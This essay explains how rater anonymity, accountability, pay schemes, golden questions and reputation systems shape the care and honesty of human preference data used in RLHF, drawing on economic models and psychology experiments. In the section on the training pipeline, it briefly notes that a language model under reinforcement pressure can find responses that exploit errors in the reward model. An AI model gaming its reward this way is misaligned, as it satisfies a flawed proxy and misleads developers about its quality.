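# How anonymity, accountability, pay and reputation affect the quality of human feedback

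## Raters, preference data and the ways a rater can be known

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI models on people's judgments of what the models write. A rater (often called an "annotator" or "labeler" in the literature) reads two or more responses to the same request and records which is better. Developers gather many thousands of these records, called preference data, and adjust the model until it writes more responses like the ones raters chose. The method suits qualities like helpfulness and tact, which most people can recognise but nobody has managed to express as a formula.

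The quality of preference data depends heavily on how much effort raters put into reaching a judgment (care) and whether they report the judgment they actually reached (honesty). Both could plausibly change with whether anyone knows who the rater is, who checks the work, what it pays and what consequences a bad record has. Direct evidence is scarce because developers publish little about how they collect the data. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as of 2026, nobody has released an open model together with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders also do not know how developers combine human judgments with judgments by other AI models when training the newest models. Much of the relevant evidence therefore comes from other activities in which people judge things, such as crowd work, peer review and wikis.

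### From a choice to a trained model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs this way. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to a wide range of written tasks, turning the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors.

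A single record holds a prompt, two responses and the rater's choice. Say a user asks whether a cold medicine is safe to take with alcohol. Response A is short and correct, response B is longer, friendlier and vague, and the rater picks A. The developer uses many such records to train a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. The usual bridge between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

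$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two responses. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1.39 gives 0.8, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Lambert points out that only the gap matters, so adding ten to every reward changes no prediction. If a share p of votes goes to A, the formula implies a gap of ln(p/(1−p)), the natural logarithm of the odds.

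A real dataset may hold only one vote on a given pair, so the developer fits the reward model to all the pairs at once. For each record, the training procedure computes a penalty, −ln P(chosen beats rejected), which is small if the model already scored the chosen response higher and large if it scored the rejected one higher. The procedure then adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. The model learns what chosen responses have in common, so it can score responses that no rater has read. This makes it useful, but it also means that a bad habit among raters can affect the scores of many responses they never saw.

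Task design can also multiply a rater's mistakes. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers then split each ranking into pairs. Nine responses make 36 pairs, so one inattentive ranking could add 36 unreliable comparisons to the data.

In the last step the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards whatever scores well. Ouyang and colleagues added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a language model under this pressure can find responses that exploit errors in the reward model. A popular shortcut, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced, drops the separate reward model and trains the language model on the preference pairs directly. Underneath, the two routes share one result, which *A Survey of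 Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that the ideally trained model gives response y to prompt x. The term π_ref is the same probability before training, r is the reward, β is the strength of the drift penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B cancels Z and shows that the new odds of writing A rather than B are the old odds multiplied by e^(gap/β), where the gap is A's reward minus B's. The split of the votes sets this gap, which determines how much training changes the odds for a given β.

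Lambert stresses that the chosen response is only better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong.

### Careless votes and dishonest votes

If careful, honest raters prefer A to B with probability 0.8, the implied reward gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With an illustrative β of 0.5, a language model that was equally likely to write either response before training writes A 16 times as often as B afterwards.

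*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless rater as one who attends to the pair with probability η and otherwise picks at random. If attentive raters choose A with probability p, A's share of all votes is ηp + (1−η)/2. When 30% of judgments are random, that share is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.15 = 0.71, and the gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90. The trained model then writes A about six times as often as B. Its preference for A is weaker, but A would still rank above B at any proportion of random judgments below 100%.

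Developers can tolerate this kind of error, up to a point. More votes will average out the randomness but will not restore the lost gap. To restore it, the developer needs to estimate how many votes are random. Christiano and colleagues simply assumed a 10% chance that the human had answered uniformly at random when they fitted their rewards. In the example, a developer who used the right figure, 30%, could recover the original 0.8 from 0.71.

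Dishonest raters can reverse the ranking that the reward model learns. Suppose 40% of raters always vote for B regardless of their opinion, perhaps because someone pays them to or because they believe a supervisor wants it. The rest are careful and honest, and 80% of them prefer A. A's share of the vote is then 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, the reward gap is about −0.08, and the reward model ranks B first. Collecting more votes from the same pool makes the wrong answer more certain. Reversing the ranking takes far fewer dishonest raters when honest opinion is closely divided. If 80% of honest raters prefer A, 37.5% of all raters must be dishonest to overturn that preference, but if only 60% prefer A, one in six is enough.

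The coin flip is a simplification, though. A bored rater could well follow a shortcut instead, and other bored raters may follow the same one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports an estimate that an AI judge with a rule favouring longer responses matched about 57% of the human choices in each of two public datasets, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. That is not far above the 50% expected by chance, and careful readers may like longer responses because they contain more. But B is the longer response in the example above, so if 40% of raters just picked the longer one, A's share would again be 0.48 without anyone lying. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the related possibility that changes in a rater's state during the work systematically distort the labels. Liu and colleagues' model also gives every pair the same chance of careful attention, which seems unlikely if some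 pairs are long and dull.

There are also cases where the rater has no settled judgment to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a rater in PRISM who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. A sceptic might call that carelessness. Their second dataset is harder to explain away, since its creators had already excluded people who failed attention checks. The less consistent half of its raters scored prompts as less harmful, by 13 points on a 100-point scale, so their inconsistency did not behave like random noise around a common average. Accountability can make someone read more closely or report more truthfully. It is less clear that it can supply an opinion where there was none. (Two raters with firm and opposite opinions are a separate matter, and neither of them need be wrong.)

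### Four degrees of identification

The conditions that might change care and honesty include how much other people can find out about the rater. There are four degrees:

- Anonymous: nobody can link the judgment to a person, or to that person's other judgments. Nobody can build up a score for the rater either, or notice that one person voted forty times.
- Pseudonymous: a lasting name or number ties the judgments to one another, but not publicly to a legal identity. A track record becomes possible. So does walking away from a bad one, if new accounts are cheap.
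- Verified: the platform has checked who the rater is, even if others see only a pseudonym. A fresh start is now hard, and the platform can attach consequences to the person as well as the account.
- Publicly named: anyone can connect the judgment with the person, including colleagues, employers and whoever made the thing under judgment.

The step from anonymous to pseudonymous links a rater's judgments to one another without revealing the rater's real-world identity. Pfitzmann and Hansen (2010) define linkability separately from anonymity in *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization*. This first step may be the most valuable of the three for quality control, since a developer assessing a rater's reliability needs the rater's other answers and has little use for a name.

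The same rater can also be more identifiable to some parties than to others. A data vendor that pays a rater will usually know their legal name. The AI laboratory that buys the data may see only a worker number, and a researcher who downloads a public release may see nothing that identifies the rater.

### To whom, for what and with what consequence

A rater can be identified without being accountable. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper on the European Union, Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and can include rewards. Transparency alone does not meet this definition because it does not guarantee that any particular forum will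 examine the conduct.

A website can therefore identify its raters without holding them accountable, or do the reverse. It could print raters' full names beside their votes but never read the votes. Another site could hold anonymous raters accountable by asking for a written reason with each vote, having a reviewer accept or reject it, and releasing payment to a one-time code. However, the second site couldn't promote a good rater or bar a bad one, because that requires at least a pseudonym.

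Any arrangement can be described by whom the rater answers to, for what, and with what consequence. Raters might answer to a reviewer at the vendor, the laboratory, other raters or the public, and the consequence might be a bonus, a lost account or embarrassment.

Developers seldom spell out what raters are accountable for, as Coyne (2026) shows in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. He distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case the designers are free to overrule them. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some authority over how the model behaves, as a representative sample of the public. The role determines which checks make sense. Golden questions, items with a known answer that the developer mixes in with ordinary ones, fit the first role well if the designers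 wrote the answers. Agreement between raters is a poor test in the third role, where Coyne sees no reason to expect it.

The role also affects what counts as honest. A rater might personally prefer B but mark A because the company's guidelines favour A. That vote is honest if the rater's job is to judge what the designers want, but it is a misreport if the job is to give the rater's own preference.

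### Crowd work, peer review and wikis as comparisons

Researchers have studied identification, pay and reputation for much longer in other settings. None of these matches preference rating on every count.

| Activity | Pay | Expertise | Checkable answer | Stakes for the person judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference rating | Usually paid, though some raters volunteer | From none to specialist | Seldom | No person under judgment, though developers care about the totals |
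| Crowd work | Paid, often by the small task | Usually little | Often | Usually none |
| Journal peer review | Mostly unpaid | High | Only for some errors | High: publication and careers |
| Wikis | Mostly unpaid | Mixed | Partly, against published sources | Moderate: other editors may see their work deleted |

Crowd work, in which strangers do small paid tasks through an online platform, is the closest match to preference annotation in pay and working conditions. Experimenters can vary the bonus or the reputation system at random and count the correct answers. The main difference is that preference annotation, as Liu and colleagues observe, typically has no "true label", unlike image classification, because raters may legitimately prefer different things. A bonus for correct answers therefore has no direct equivalent in preference annotation. Crowd experiments are also a better guide to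 how carefully raters work than to how honestly they answer, since few people have a reason to lie about what is in a photograph.

Peer review resembles the harder kinds of preference rating, since it asks for an overall judgment of a long text and two competent reviewers can disagree. Journals have also run trials that randomly assigned whether a reviewer's name would be disclosed. But a named reviewer judges a colleague who may later review the reviewer's own work or sit on a hiring committee, while preference raters face no retaliation from a language model. If signing a review makes people kinder, naming preference raters probably affects them less, unless they too have someone to fear or please.

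Wikis and comment sections provide a lot of data, and some sites have changed their identity rules for all users on a single date, which lets researchers compare behaviour before and after. But most contributors are volunteers who choose what to work on, so they may be a poor guide to how people behave when paid to work through an assigned queue. Their work also stays visible, and other editors can quickly correct it, whereas a preference vote goes into a dataset and is usually fed to a training algorithm before another person sees it.

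## What economic theory predicts about pay, reputation and being identified

Economists studied hidden effort, disposable identities and the wish to look competent long before anyone paid people to compare chatbot answers. Their models make definite predictions about raters, but each rests on assumptions that preference rating may not meet.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

A company that buys preference data can see a rater's votes but not whether the rater read both responses. Careful reading takes effort and mostly benefits the company, so a rater on a flat wage has a reason to skimp. Economists call this problem moral hazard. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) sets out the standard remedy, a contract that ties payment to an outcome the buyer can observe.

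In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues apply this model to preference annotation. The company announces a payment rule, and the rater then chooses η, the share of pairs that get real attention, to maximise

$$U_{\text{rater}} = G(w) - E(\eta)$$

where w is the pay, G(w) is how much the rater values it and E(η) is the cost of the effort. The model assumes that each extra dollar adds a little less to G than the one before. This makes the rater risk-averse, so a sure $50 is better than an even chance of $100 or nothing. It also assumes that effort never gets cheaper at the margin, so going from 95% to 96% attention costs at least as much as going from 50% to 51%.

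The company wants good data at a low wage. If it could observe the rater's level of attention, η, it would specify the level it wanted and pay a fixed sum just large enough for the rater to accept. In practice it has to infer η from a test, which leaves it somewhat worse off. The question is how fast this shortfall shrinks as the test gets longer.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study a common test in which a company pays all raters a base wage and adds a bonus if their answers to a set of golden questions imply that they were attentive enough.

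### What 20 golden questions reveal

In the simplest version of the model, the rater gets a golden question right with probability (1 + cη)/2. The constant c measures how well the question separates attention from guessing. Suppose attentive raters give the expected answer 95% of the time, which makes c equal to 0.9. A careful rater (η = 1) then gets each question right with probability 0.95, a half-careful rater (η = 0.5) with probability 0.725, and someone flipping a coin with probability 0.5. The binomial formula gives their chances of earning the bonus on a test of 20 questions:

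| Pass mark | Careful rater | Half-careful rater | Coin-flipper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 99.7% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 17 of 20 | 98.4% | 16% | 0.1% |
| 18 of 20 | 92.5% | 6% | 0.02% |

Twenty questions are plenty for catching a rater who never reads anything, but half-careful raters are harder to catch. With a pass mark of 16, a third of them get the bonus. A pass mark of 18 denies it to nearly all of them, but also to about one careful rater in 13.

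These numbers depend on the questions having clear answers. If attentive raters gave the expected answer only 60% of the time, a careful rater would average 12 out of 20 and a half-careful one 11, and no pass mark could reliably separate them. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend golden questions with near-certain answers. They also recommend making these questions look like ordinary ones, because a rater who can spot them can answer only the test questions carefully. A trial on the crowdwork platform Prolific supported this second recommendation. They suggest using a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred.

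### Why raters settle just above the pass mark

In the table, each rater's attention is fixed, but a rater who knows the rules can adjust it. Suppose the bonus is worth $10 to the rater, and attending to a fraction η of pairs costs 6η² dollars in effort, so full attention costs $6 and half attention costs $1.50. To pass, the rater must get at least 80% of the golden questions right, which is the average score of someone who attends to 67% of pairs.

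With 20 golden questions, full attention earns the bonus almost every time and leaves the rater $3.97 ahead on average. Attention of 85% earns it 92% of the time and leaves them $4.90 ahead, which is the best they can do. With a longer test the rater can cut it finer:

| Golden questions | Attention the rater chooses | Chance of missing the bonus | Chance of missing it if attention stayed at 85% |
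|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 85% | 8% | 8% |
| 100 | 80% | 3% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 73% | 0.8% | Practically zero |

The rater weighs the gain from slightly more attention against the effort it takes. Near the pass mark, extra attention noticeably raises the chance of a bonus. It barely changes that chance well above the mark, where the rater would pass anyway, or well below it, where they would fail anyway. Plotted against attention, the gain is therefore a bell-shaped curve centred near the mark. The rater stops adding attention at the point on the right-hand slope where the gain just offsets the extra effort.

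More golden questions make the score less noisy, so the bell gets narrower (its width shrinks like 1/√n) and taller (its height grows like √n). Suppose the rater stops z standard errors above the mark. The gain from extra attention there is proportional to

$$\sqrt{n}\; e^{-z^2/2}$$

and it has to equal the cost of extra effort, which hardly changes with n. So the exponential term must shrink like 1/√n, which means that z grows only like √(ln n). The rater's margin above the mark, measured in attention, is roughly z/√n and vanishes as n grows. The chance of missing the bonus is the tail of the bell beyond z, which is close to the exponential term divided by z:

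$$P(\text{miss}) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{n \ln n}}$$

A rater whose attention never changed would stay the same distance above the bonus threshold as n grew, while the noise shrank. Their z would grow in proportion to √n, and their chance of missing the bonus would fall exponentially, as the last column of the table shows.

The company can respond by raising the mark. If it wants 85% attention from a thousand-question test, it can set the mark just below the score that 85% attention produces, and the rater will again settle slightly above it. This gets the company the effort it wants, but the rater may still miss the bonus, and a risk-averse rater wants higher average pay for bearing that risk. The extra pay is roughly proportional to the variance of the rater's income, and so to the chance of missing the bonus. That is why the company's shortfall shrinks only at the rate 1/√(n log n).

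Frick, Iijima and Ishii had earlier found an exponential rate for bonuses, but in a model where the agent picks from a short list of effort levels. If a rater could only be careful or half-careful, a long test would distinguish the two almost perfectly. Liu and colleagues get the slower rate because they let attention vary continuously, which seems right for someone working through hundreds of pairs.

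### Pay in proportion to the score

The alternative is proportional pay, which rewards the rater for each golden question they get right. Extra attention then brings the same gain at every level, so the rater has no passing mark to stay just above. The variance of an average over n questions falls at the rate 1/n, and so does the shortfall. Liu and colleagues prove that no payment rule achieves a faster rate. By these formulas, going from 100 golden questions to 400 cuts the shortfall by 75% under proportional pay and by about 56% under a bonus. These rates apply to long tests, though, and are little help in judging which scheme does better at 20 questions.

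How much any of this matters depends on how much raters dislike risk. For a risk-neutral rater, who cares only about average pay, Liu and colleagues show that proportional pay removes the shortfall entirely, even with a single golden question. Someone who needs this week's bonus for the rent is probably far from risk-neutral. Someone who collects dozens of small bonuses a year may be fairly close, since the luck averages out. (The habit of settling just above the pass mark does not need risk aversion at all.)

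The risk-neutral result also assumes that the company can set the base wage as low as it likes. In the example above, the company must pay $22.67 times the fraction of golden questions answered correctly to induce 85% attention. That comes to about $20 on average, for effort worth $4.34. To recover the difference, the company would need a negative base wage, and a worker who guessed every answer would end up owing it money. Platforms can hardly charge people for working, and the standard model in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* rules out negative payments. A practical compromise is to start paying at a score of 50%, which anyone can get by guessing. The same rate then costs the company about $8.67 on average, slightly less than the $9.23 it would spend on the bonus.

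Both Liu papers also assume that the company knows what effort costs the rater. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) drops this assumption and gives the example of a data-labelling platform that gets a new worker each round and has to learn from experience what bonus to offer. Every payment rule in that model splits workers into those who find high effort worthwhile and those who do not. A larger bonus moves more workers into the first group, but the platform also pays more to those who would have worked hard anyway.

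Paying for accuracy works less well when raters use AI to do the job. If an AI assistant is wrong on 2% of items, checking all its suggestions can raise a rater's score by at most two percentage points, so accuracy-based pay gives the rater almost no reason to check. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proposes mixing in "sentinel" tasks on which the assistant is likely to fail, such as suggestions the company has deliberately corrupted, and paying a bonus for each one the rater gets right. Under the paper's assumptions, this guarantees some minimum effort on every task, provided raters cannot recognise the sentinels. Golden questions chosen in the usual way would probably not work as sentinels. Liu and colleagues pick the pairs about which a trained reward model is most certain, and a chatbot would presumably get those right too.

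### Reputation when a new account is cheap

A company can also reward care over time by keeping a record for each rater and giving more work to those with good records. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, asked what happens to such a system when people can drop a bad record and start again.

Suppose a rater earns $150 a week. The rater values the effort of careful work at $40, which leaves $110, and the effort of half-careful work at $10, which leaves $140. The rater's next-best job would leave $90 after effort. Assume for now that the platform always catches half-careful work at the end of the week, after paying for it, and closes the account.

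If the rater can never return, skimping gains $30 once and then costs $20 a week for as long as they would have stayed. A rater with a 10% chance of leaving in any given week can expect to stay nine more weeks, so they stand to lose $180. But if a new account costs $2, the rater can skimp every week, re-register every weekend and net $138 a week. That is more than the $110 from honest work, so the reputation system doesn't deter skimping.

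The platform can restore the deterrent by treating newcomers badly. If it pays $35 less in a rater's first week, getting caught costs $37 in the following week. Because the rater has a 10% chance of leaving before then, the expected cost is $33.30, just above the $30 gain. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues" and give examples from online trading. New sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and newcomers to an online market in Magic playing cards had to mail their cards first and hope the other trader would do the same.

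Dues fall on honest newcomers too, but Friedman and Resnick prove that no arrangement does appreciably better in a large population whose members sometimes make mistakes. In their model, strangers meet at random, can cooperate or cheat, and see the history attached to each other's current identifier. If nobody ever made a mistake, the group could trust newcomers by default and withdraw that trust only after somebody had cheated. In a large population, however, somebody slips up in almost every round. If a tenth of the players leave each round, the group produces about 5% less under dues than it would with full cooperation.

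The deterrent also depends on raters expecting to stay. In the money example, it fails if the rater has a one-in-four chance of leaving each week, because the expected cost of getting caught drops to $27.75. A rater who knows it is their last week faces no deterrent. Friedman and Resnick assume that players do not know when they will leave, a strong assumption for raters on a project with a published end date.

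Detection is also weaker than the example assumed. A test of 20 golden questions with a pass mark of 16 catches a half-careful rater only 68% of the time, so the first-week discount would have to exceed $47. Even with a $35 discount, honest people who only want a week's work would clear $73, less than the $90 they could make elsewhere, while a half-careful short-term rater would clear $103. The discount can therefore drive away honest short-term raters and keep the careless ones.

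A refundable deposit avoids this. If the platform holds $45 and keeps it when a rater fails the test, skimping is unprofitable even in the last week, and honest raters nearly always get their money back. Friedman and Resnick preferred plain entry fees to deposits for the internet at large, because someone has to decide whether a deposit is forfeited, and strangers online seldom trust anyone to do that. A data vendor already judges its raters' work, so this objection is weaker there. Both fees and deposits exclude people who can't spare the money, and an amount that poorer raters can afford may be too small to deter richer ones.

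The other solution is to make accounts impossible to replace. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, in which a trusted intermediary checks each person's identity and certifies one pseudonym per person for each community. Members can then treat anyone without a certificate as a likely cheat, and there is no need to impose dues on newcomers. This is the verified condition, though the intermediary doesn't have to know who uses which pseudonym. An encryption technique called a blind signature lets it certify a pseudonym without seeing it. It is as if the applicant sealed the pseudonym in an envelope lined with carbon paper, and the intermediary checked the applicant's identity and signed the outside, copying the signature onto the page inside.

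### Reporting the expected answer

Pay and reputation can make a rater more careful, but a rater who wants to look good may also become less honest. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models an expert who receives private information about some fact and reports on it to an evaluator. The evaluator later learns the truth, compares it with the report and revises their opinion of the expert's ability. The expert cares only about this opinion. In this model, the expert typically does not want to report truthfully, even though accurate reports make an expert look accurate.

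Suppose the common view is that response A is better with probability 0.8, perhaps because it came from the stronger model. A rater reads both responses and concludes that B is better. Readings like this one are right 70% of the time, whichever response is better. Combining the two pieces of information by Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A \text{ better} \mid \text{reading favours } B) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

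So A is still more likely to be the better response, and a rater who wants to turn out right will report A whichever response their own reading favours. Because the report is the same whatever the rater saw, a sensible evaluator learns nothing from it about either the responses or the rater.

By the same calculation, when there are two possible answers, honest reporting is possible only if the probability the common view gives its favoured answer is no higher than the accuracy of the rater's own reading. If the common view gave A a probability of 0.6 and the rater's reading were 70% accurate, a reading for B would lower the probability of A to 0.39, and the rater would report B. If the common view gave A a probability of 0.8, the condition would fail because 0.8 is higher than 0.7.

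Each rater's report of A is a reasonable guess about which response is better, but the reports can mislead when they are added up. Suppose 25 raters read the pair independently and B is better. If they all report what they saw, a majority picks B about 98% of the time, but if they all try to look right, all 25 report A. The company then trains its reward model on a unanimous vote for A, although the raters together had very good evidence for B.

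When experts' private information can take more than two values, Ottaviani and Sørensen find that full honesty is almost never stable. Experts can still convey something, such as whether they lean above or below the expected value, but they have a reason to move each report towards what the evaluator already expects. Ranking raters on a leaderboard wouldn't necessarily help, because if their private information is independent and coming first brings no special reward, their incentives are the same as a single rater's. In a laboratory test, *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani found that people reported more truthfully when the state of the world was more uncertain, as the theory predicts, but they also found two patterns that the standard theory did not predict.

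*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) notes that most models in this literature predict that agents slant their reports towards the evaluator's prior beliefs, but a few predict that agents exaggerate their disagreement. Ottaviani and Sørensen find something similar for experts who know how good they are, if the evaluator expects them to report their overall conclusion rather than their raw evidence. A firmer common view also does not always make communication worse. Vong (2025), in *Reputational cheap talk versus prior information*, finds that the evaluator ignores the expert altogether only when the prior information is of middling quality.

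Pay could give raters a reason to report honestly if the correct answer were eventually known. Suppose the company paid $1 for a correct A and $4 for a correct B. A rater whose reading favours B would expect $0.63 from reporting A and $1.47 from reporting B. A rater whose reading favours A would expect $0.90 from reporting A and $0.39 from reporting B. Both would expect to earn more by reporting honestly, because the company pays more for being right about the unlikely answer. Peer prediction tries to do something comparable without a correct answer to check against.

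Most preference pairs have no correct answer, so a supervisor evaluating a rater can only compare the vote with their own opinion, and a rater who wants to impress the supervisor has to guess that opinion. If the supervisor favours A with probability 0.8 and the rater's own taste is no guide to the supervisor's, the rater's estimate stays at 0.8 whichever response they prefer. The rater therefore has a stronger incentive to vote for A than in the original model, where the vote could turn out to be wrong. Guessing the supervisor's opinion does little harm when raters are meant to apply the designers' standards, but it erases minority views when raters are meant to represent the public.

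### Seeing the vote without seeing the result

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes between an employer seeing what an agent did and seeing how it turned out. Seeing the results helps the employer, but seeing the agent's decisions can leave the employer worse off.

His main example translates easily to raters. Suppose half of all responses contain a subtle error, and half of all raters are experts. An expert always notices an error when there is one, but also mistakenly perceives one half the time when there is none. A non-expert always guesses. Experts therefore perceive errors more often than non-experts do, so reporting an error makes a rater look more like an expert.

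Suppose a reviewer sees each verdict, later learns the truth, and expects raters to report their honest impressions. If a rater reports an error that exists, the reviewer puts the probability that the rater is an expert at 2/3. If the rater misses a real error, that probability drops to 0. If there was no error, it stays at 1/2 whatever the rater reported. Reporting an error is therefore never worse for the rater's reputation than reporting none, and sometimes better, so every rater reports one every time. The verdicts are right half the time, and the reviewer cannot tell experts from non-experts.

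Now suppose the reviewer learns only whether each verdict was right. A correct verdict raises the probability that the rater is an expert to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 2/5. The rater does best by reporting their real impression, which is right 5/8 of the time. The reviewer gets better verdicts and learns something about which raters are experts.

Hiding decisions helps in this example because one verdict makes the rater look much more skilled than the other does, but it is not always better. Prat shows that if experts raised false alarms on at most a quarter of the error-free responses, raters would still report honestly when the reviewer could see their verdicts, and seeing them would help the reviewer identify the experts. A data vendor could get the benefits of concealment by having software grade the golden questions and showing supervisors only each rater's score.

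Prat also considers cases where results only sometimes become known. Fear of being proved wrong keeps a rater from always choosing the impressive answer, so the less often results appear, the less of the decision the employer should see. He concludes that an employer should not reveal a decision before its consequences are known. Preference rating conflicts with this advice because the vote is recorded immediately, while its consequence is a tiny contribution to a model trained on data from many people. Liu and colleagues point out that the model's performance is a delayed and noisy measure of any one rater's work. Publishing raters' names beside their votes would let more people see the decision without telling them anything more about the result.

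Anonymity removes the motive to impress, since nobody can form an opinion of a rater they can't identify. It also removes most of the reward for being careful. Prat describes a 1993 model by Prendergast in which a worker gathers information for a boss and has some idea of what the boss already believes. If pay depends on the report, the worker puts in effort but slants the report towards the boss's view, whereas a worker whose pay is independent of the report is completely honest but does as little work as possible.

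## Laboratory experiments on anonymity and accountability

Psychologists have run experiments to look for both of the effects that Prendergast modelled, extra effort and slanted reports. In a typical experiment, everyone judges the same material. The researcher tells a random half that they will have to explain their judgments to someone, and promises the other half that their answers will be anonymous.

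Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed these experiments in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, which is organised around when accountability reduces errors of judgment, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. They point out that the usual instruction combines several things: another person is present, the participant is identifiable, someone will evaluate the answer, and the participant has to give reasons.

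### When expecting to explain oneself helps

Lerner and Tetlock conclude that accountability produces more careful, self-critical thinking under fairly narrow conditions. Before forming an opinion, people must know that they will have to justify it to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience must be reasonably well informed, want an accurate answer, care more about how people reached their answer than about which answer it is, and have a legitimate reason to ask. Because people cannot then just say what the audience wants to hear, their best preparation is to think of the objections a sensible stranger might raise, which requires reading the evidence properly.

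The timing of accountability matters because people find it hard to reread evidence with an open mind. In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, participants read the evidence from a murder case, with the incriminating material either first or last. Participants who were not accountable gave too much weight to whatever came first, and so did those who learned only after reading that they would have to justify their verdict. Those who knew beforehand did not. A rater comparing two long responses could likewise give too much weight to the one at the top of the screen. Asking for reasons after the vote, without warning, would come too late to prevent this.

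In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989), participants gave their opinions on political issues. Some expected to explain themselves to a liberal, some to a conservative and some to a person of unknown views, while others answered confidentially. Some wrote down their thoughts before committing to an opinion, and others did so afterwards. Participants who knew the audience's views shifted their stated opinions towards those views, with little extra thought. Those facing an unknown audience considered more sides of the issue. Those who had already committed to an opinion spent most of their effort defending it.

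Formal models of reputation predict this conformity to a known audience, and both students and professionals show it. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) ran a simulated meeting about an advertisement with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, instead of the most accurate information.

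These findings are hard to apply to raters who are employed for months. An experimenter can easily hide an audience's views for an hour, but a rater whose work is marked "accepted" or "rejected" every week will learn what the reviewer likes. People also seek out this information. In an interview in Government Executive (2017), Tetlock noted that political leaders routinely spend a lot of time with their pollsters, who track the public mood. A vendor could slow raters' learning by rotating reviewers, or by having reviewers comment on a rater's reasons without revealing which response they prefer.

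Even under good conditions, extra effort corrects only errors caused by too little effort. According to Lerner and Tetlock, it does not help people who lack the training to see their mistake, and it makes some mistakes worse. A person who is worried about missing something may give weight to irrelevant details. A rater with no medical knowledge will not discover a wrong dosage by reading the answer twice. If that rater has to write a reason, they can easily defend "it includes more detail", whether or not the detail is correct.

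It is also hard to tell from a person's answer whether accountability changed their thinking or only what they said. A National Academies chapter on intelligence analysts distinguishes changes in what analysts say they think from changes in how they think, and notes that the audience's views, status and tolerance of dissent can influence either. Preference data doesn't show which change occurred, because both are recorded as the same vote.

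### More admissions, less accuracy

Survey researchers have long promised anonymity to get honest answers about embarrassing subjects. People admit to more undesirable behaviour and opinions when nobody can identify them, and researchers often took the extra admissions as evidence of extra honesty. Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* that more admissions do not necessarily mean more honesty, because anonymity might also make people less careful.

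Anonymity can increase admissions while making answers less accurate overall. Suppose 30 of 100 students have cheated in an exam. When students can be identified, 20 of the 30 admit it and the other 70 correctly say they did not cheat, so there are 20 admissions and 90 correct answers. When the survey is anonymous, 25 of the 30 admit it, but ten of the innocent students rush through the form and tick the wrong box. Admissions rise to 35 while correct answers fall to 85. A researcher who counted only admissions would think the anonymous survey had worked better.

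Lelkes and colleagues ran three studies in which some college students answered completely anonymously and others did not. Anonymity sometimes increased the number of undesirable things students reported about themselves, but it consistently made their reports less accurate. It also increased satisficing, which means giving an answer that is just good enough to get to the next question.

This is the closest experimental evidence on how anonymity affects people filling in forms, but the students had few other reasons to be careful, whereas paid raters may also have golden questions to pass and an account to protect. The experiments also compared complete anonymity with being identifiable, so they don't show whether a lasting pseudonym would have kept the students careful. It might well have, if people are careful because somebody could look at all their answers together and notice carelessness.

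Anonymity does not guarantee candour either. Coffman, Coffman and Ericson, in *Size of LGBT Population and Magnitude of Anti-Gay Sentiment*, asked about sexuality under anonymous and very private conditions and still found substantial under-reporting. They compared direct answers with a veiled method, in which participants see a list of statements and report only how many are true of them. Half the participants get a list that includes the sensitive statement. If the average count is 1.9 without it and 2.1 with it, then it is true of about 20% of people, although no individual has revealed anything. The veiled method raised the share reporting a non-heterosexual identity by 65%, and the share disapproving of an openly gay manager by 67%. Some people apparently hide such things even from a computer that does not know their name. (The method produces only a group total, so it could measure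 raters' attitudes but could not label one person's preference between two responses.)

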